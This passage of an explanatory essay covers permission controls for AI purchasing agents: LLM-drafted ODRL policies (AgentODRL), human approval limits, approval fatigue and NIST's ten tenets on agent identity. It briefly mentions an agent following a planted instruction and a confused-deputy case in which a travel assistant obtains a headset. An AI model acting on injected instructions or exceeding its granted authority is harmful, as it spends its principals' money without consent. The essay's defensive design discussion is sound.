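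None of these figures measures whether approvers make good decisions. Lee and Lee count a dangerous edit as handled once the software sends it to a reviewer, and they call the reviewer's success rate the open question. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved some forbidden actions even with the most helpful screen. A reclassification that looks like a corrected label may be harder to spot than those actions.

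### When a language model drafts the policy

ODRL is hard to write by hand, so firms will be tempted to let a language model do it. *AgentODRL* (Zhong, Huang and Du, 2025) describes a system that translates ordinary language into ODRL policies. One agent examines the text and decides which others to use. If a clause refers to another clause, a rewriting agent copies in the missing content. If the text contains several independent policies, a splitting agent separates them. Another agent then writes the ODRL.

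The system checks the result in two ways. A SHACL validator tests whether the policy follows the ODRL standard and returns any errors to the writing agent, which tries again. A small language model trained for this task extracts a list of the parties, assets, actions and other important points from the original text, and the writing agent compares its policy with that list.

Zhong and colleagues started with 70 examples from sources such as academic papers, licences and privacy laws. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to expand the collection to 770 by changing details such as the organisations and datasets while keeping the logic, then reviewed the cases by hand. Their system's average score for grammar was 5.39% higher than the best previous method's, and its score for meaning was 14.52% higher. Most of the cases are variations on the 70 originals, so the test covers fewer than 770 kinds of rule.

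The grammar score would not catch a wrong limit. If the manager wrote "up to €200" and the system produced a rule for €2,000, the policy would still be valid ODRL. A check on meaning should catch that error, because the policy would not match the text. But if the office assistant, who has no authority to issue such a rule, typed "agent A may order up to €2,000 from any supplier", the system could translate it faithfully and get full marks on both scores.

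Deciding whether a policy should take effect is a separate step. Lee and Lee examined AgentODRL and three other systems that generate policies or ontologies, and found none in which a person or a rule authorises the output for use. They don't consider this a fault, because those studies were meant to measure the quality of the output. The danger is that a firm may treat a high score as approval. Lee and Lee also describe ActGov, in which a language model proposes rules for tool use and administrators confirm them, but its fully automatic version omits the confirmation.

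I would let a language model draft the manager's mandate, provided that she sees the old and new limits side by side, in plain terms, before she signs. She can read "Unattended limit: €200 before, €400 now" in a few seconds. She would be much less likely to notice the change in a page of JSON, even if it had passed every automatic check.

### NIST's ten tenets

US government guidance now separates an agent's choices from its permissions. Booth, two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, set out ten tenets on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The project began in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 responses.

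The main requirements, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, correspond closely to parts of the office-supplies example:

| Requirement in the tenets | Office-supplies example |
|---|---|
| each agent has its own identity, which leads back to whoever launched it | Alder's records show agent A, not the manager |
| access is minimal, temporary and revocable | grant G1 covers three suppliers and the manager can revoke it |
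| people become involved when the stakes rise | the manager confirms orders above €200 |
| an agent's permissions are separate from what it decides to try | the proxy decides whether an order goes through |
| the agent cannot alter the record of its actions, and tampering leaves evidence | each log entry contains a hash of the previous one |

The requirement about permissions matters most here. Agent A's proxy already meets it, since it refuses a €620 order whether the language model misread a request or followed a planted instruction. NIST's position, according to Biometric Update, is that "guardrails alone are insufficient". (Guardrails are measures that steer a model's behaviour or filter its output.)

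NIST also expects the tenets to work together. Preventing a confused deputy requires controls on delegation, minimal access, separate policy, and access decisions that are always the same for the same request. Agent A's proxy meets the last two requirements, but they weren't enough to stop the travel-booking assistant from obtaining a headset.

The tenet on human involvement has to account for approval fatigue. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese article about a NIST post from August, reports NIST's warning that people who receive frequent approval requests may start accepting them by reflex, which NIST compares to growing tired of login prompts on a phone. NIST mentions one alternative called a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the system stops the agent if it leaves that range. Grant G1 works in much the same way. Lowering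 its unattended limit from €200 to €20 would send the manager more orders, but she might examine each one less carefully.

NIST acknowledges that standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the tenets, as telling an industry conference that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST starts this kind of work. He added that the community is divided, with more people in favour of extending existing standards than replacing them. NIST plans to test the tenets in business and consumer settings, then publish a practice guide with example systems built from commercially available technology.
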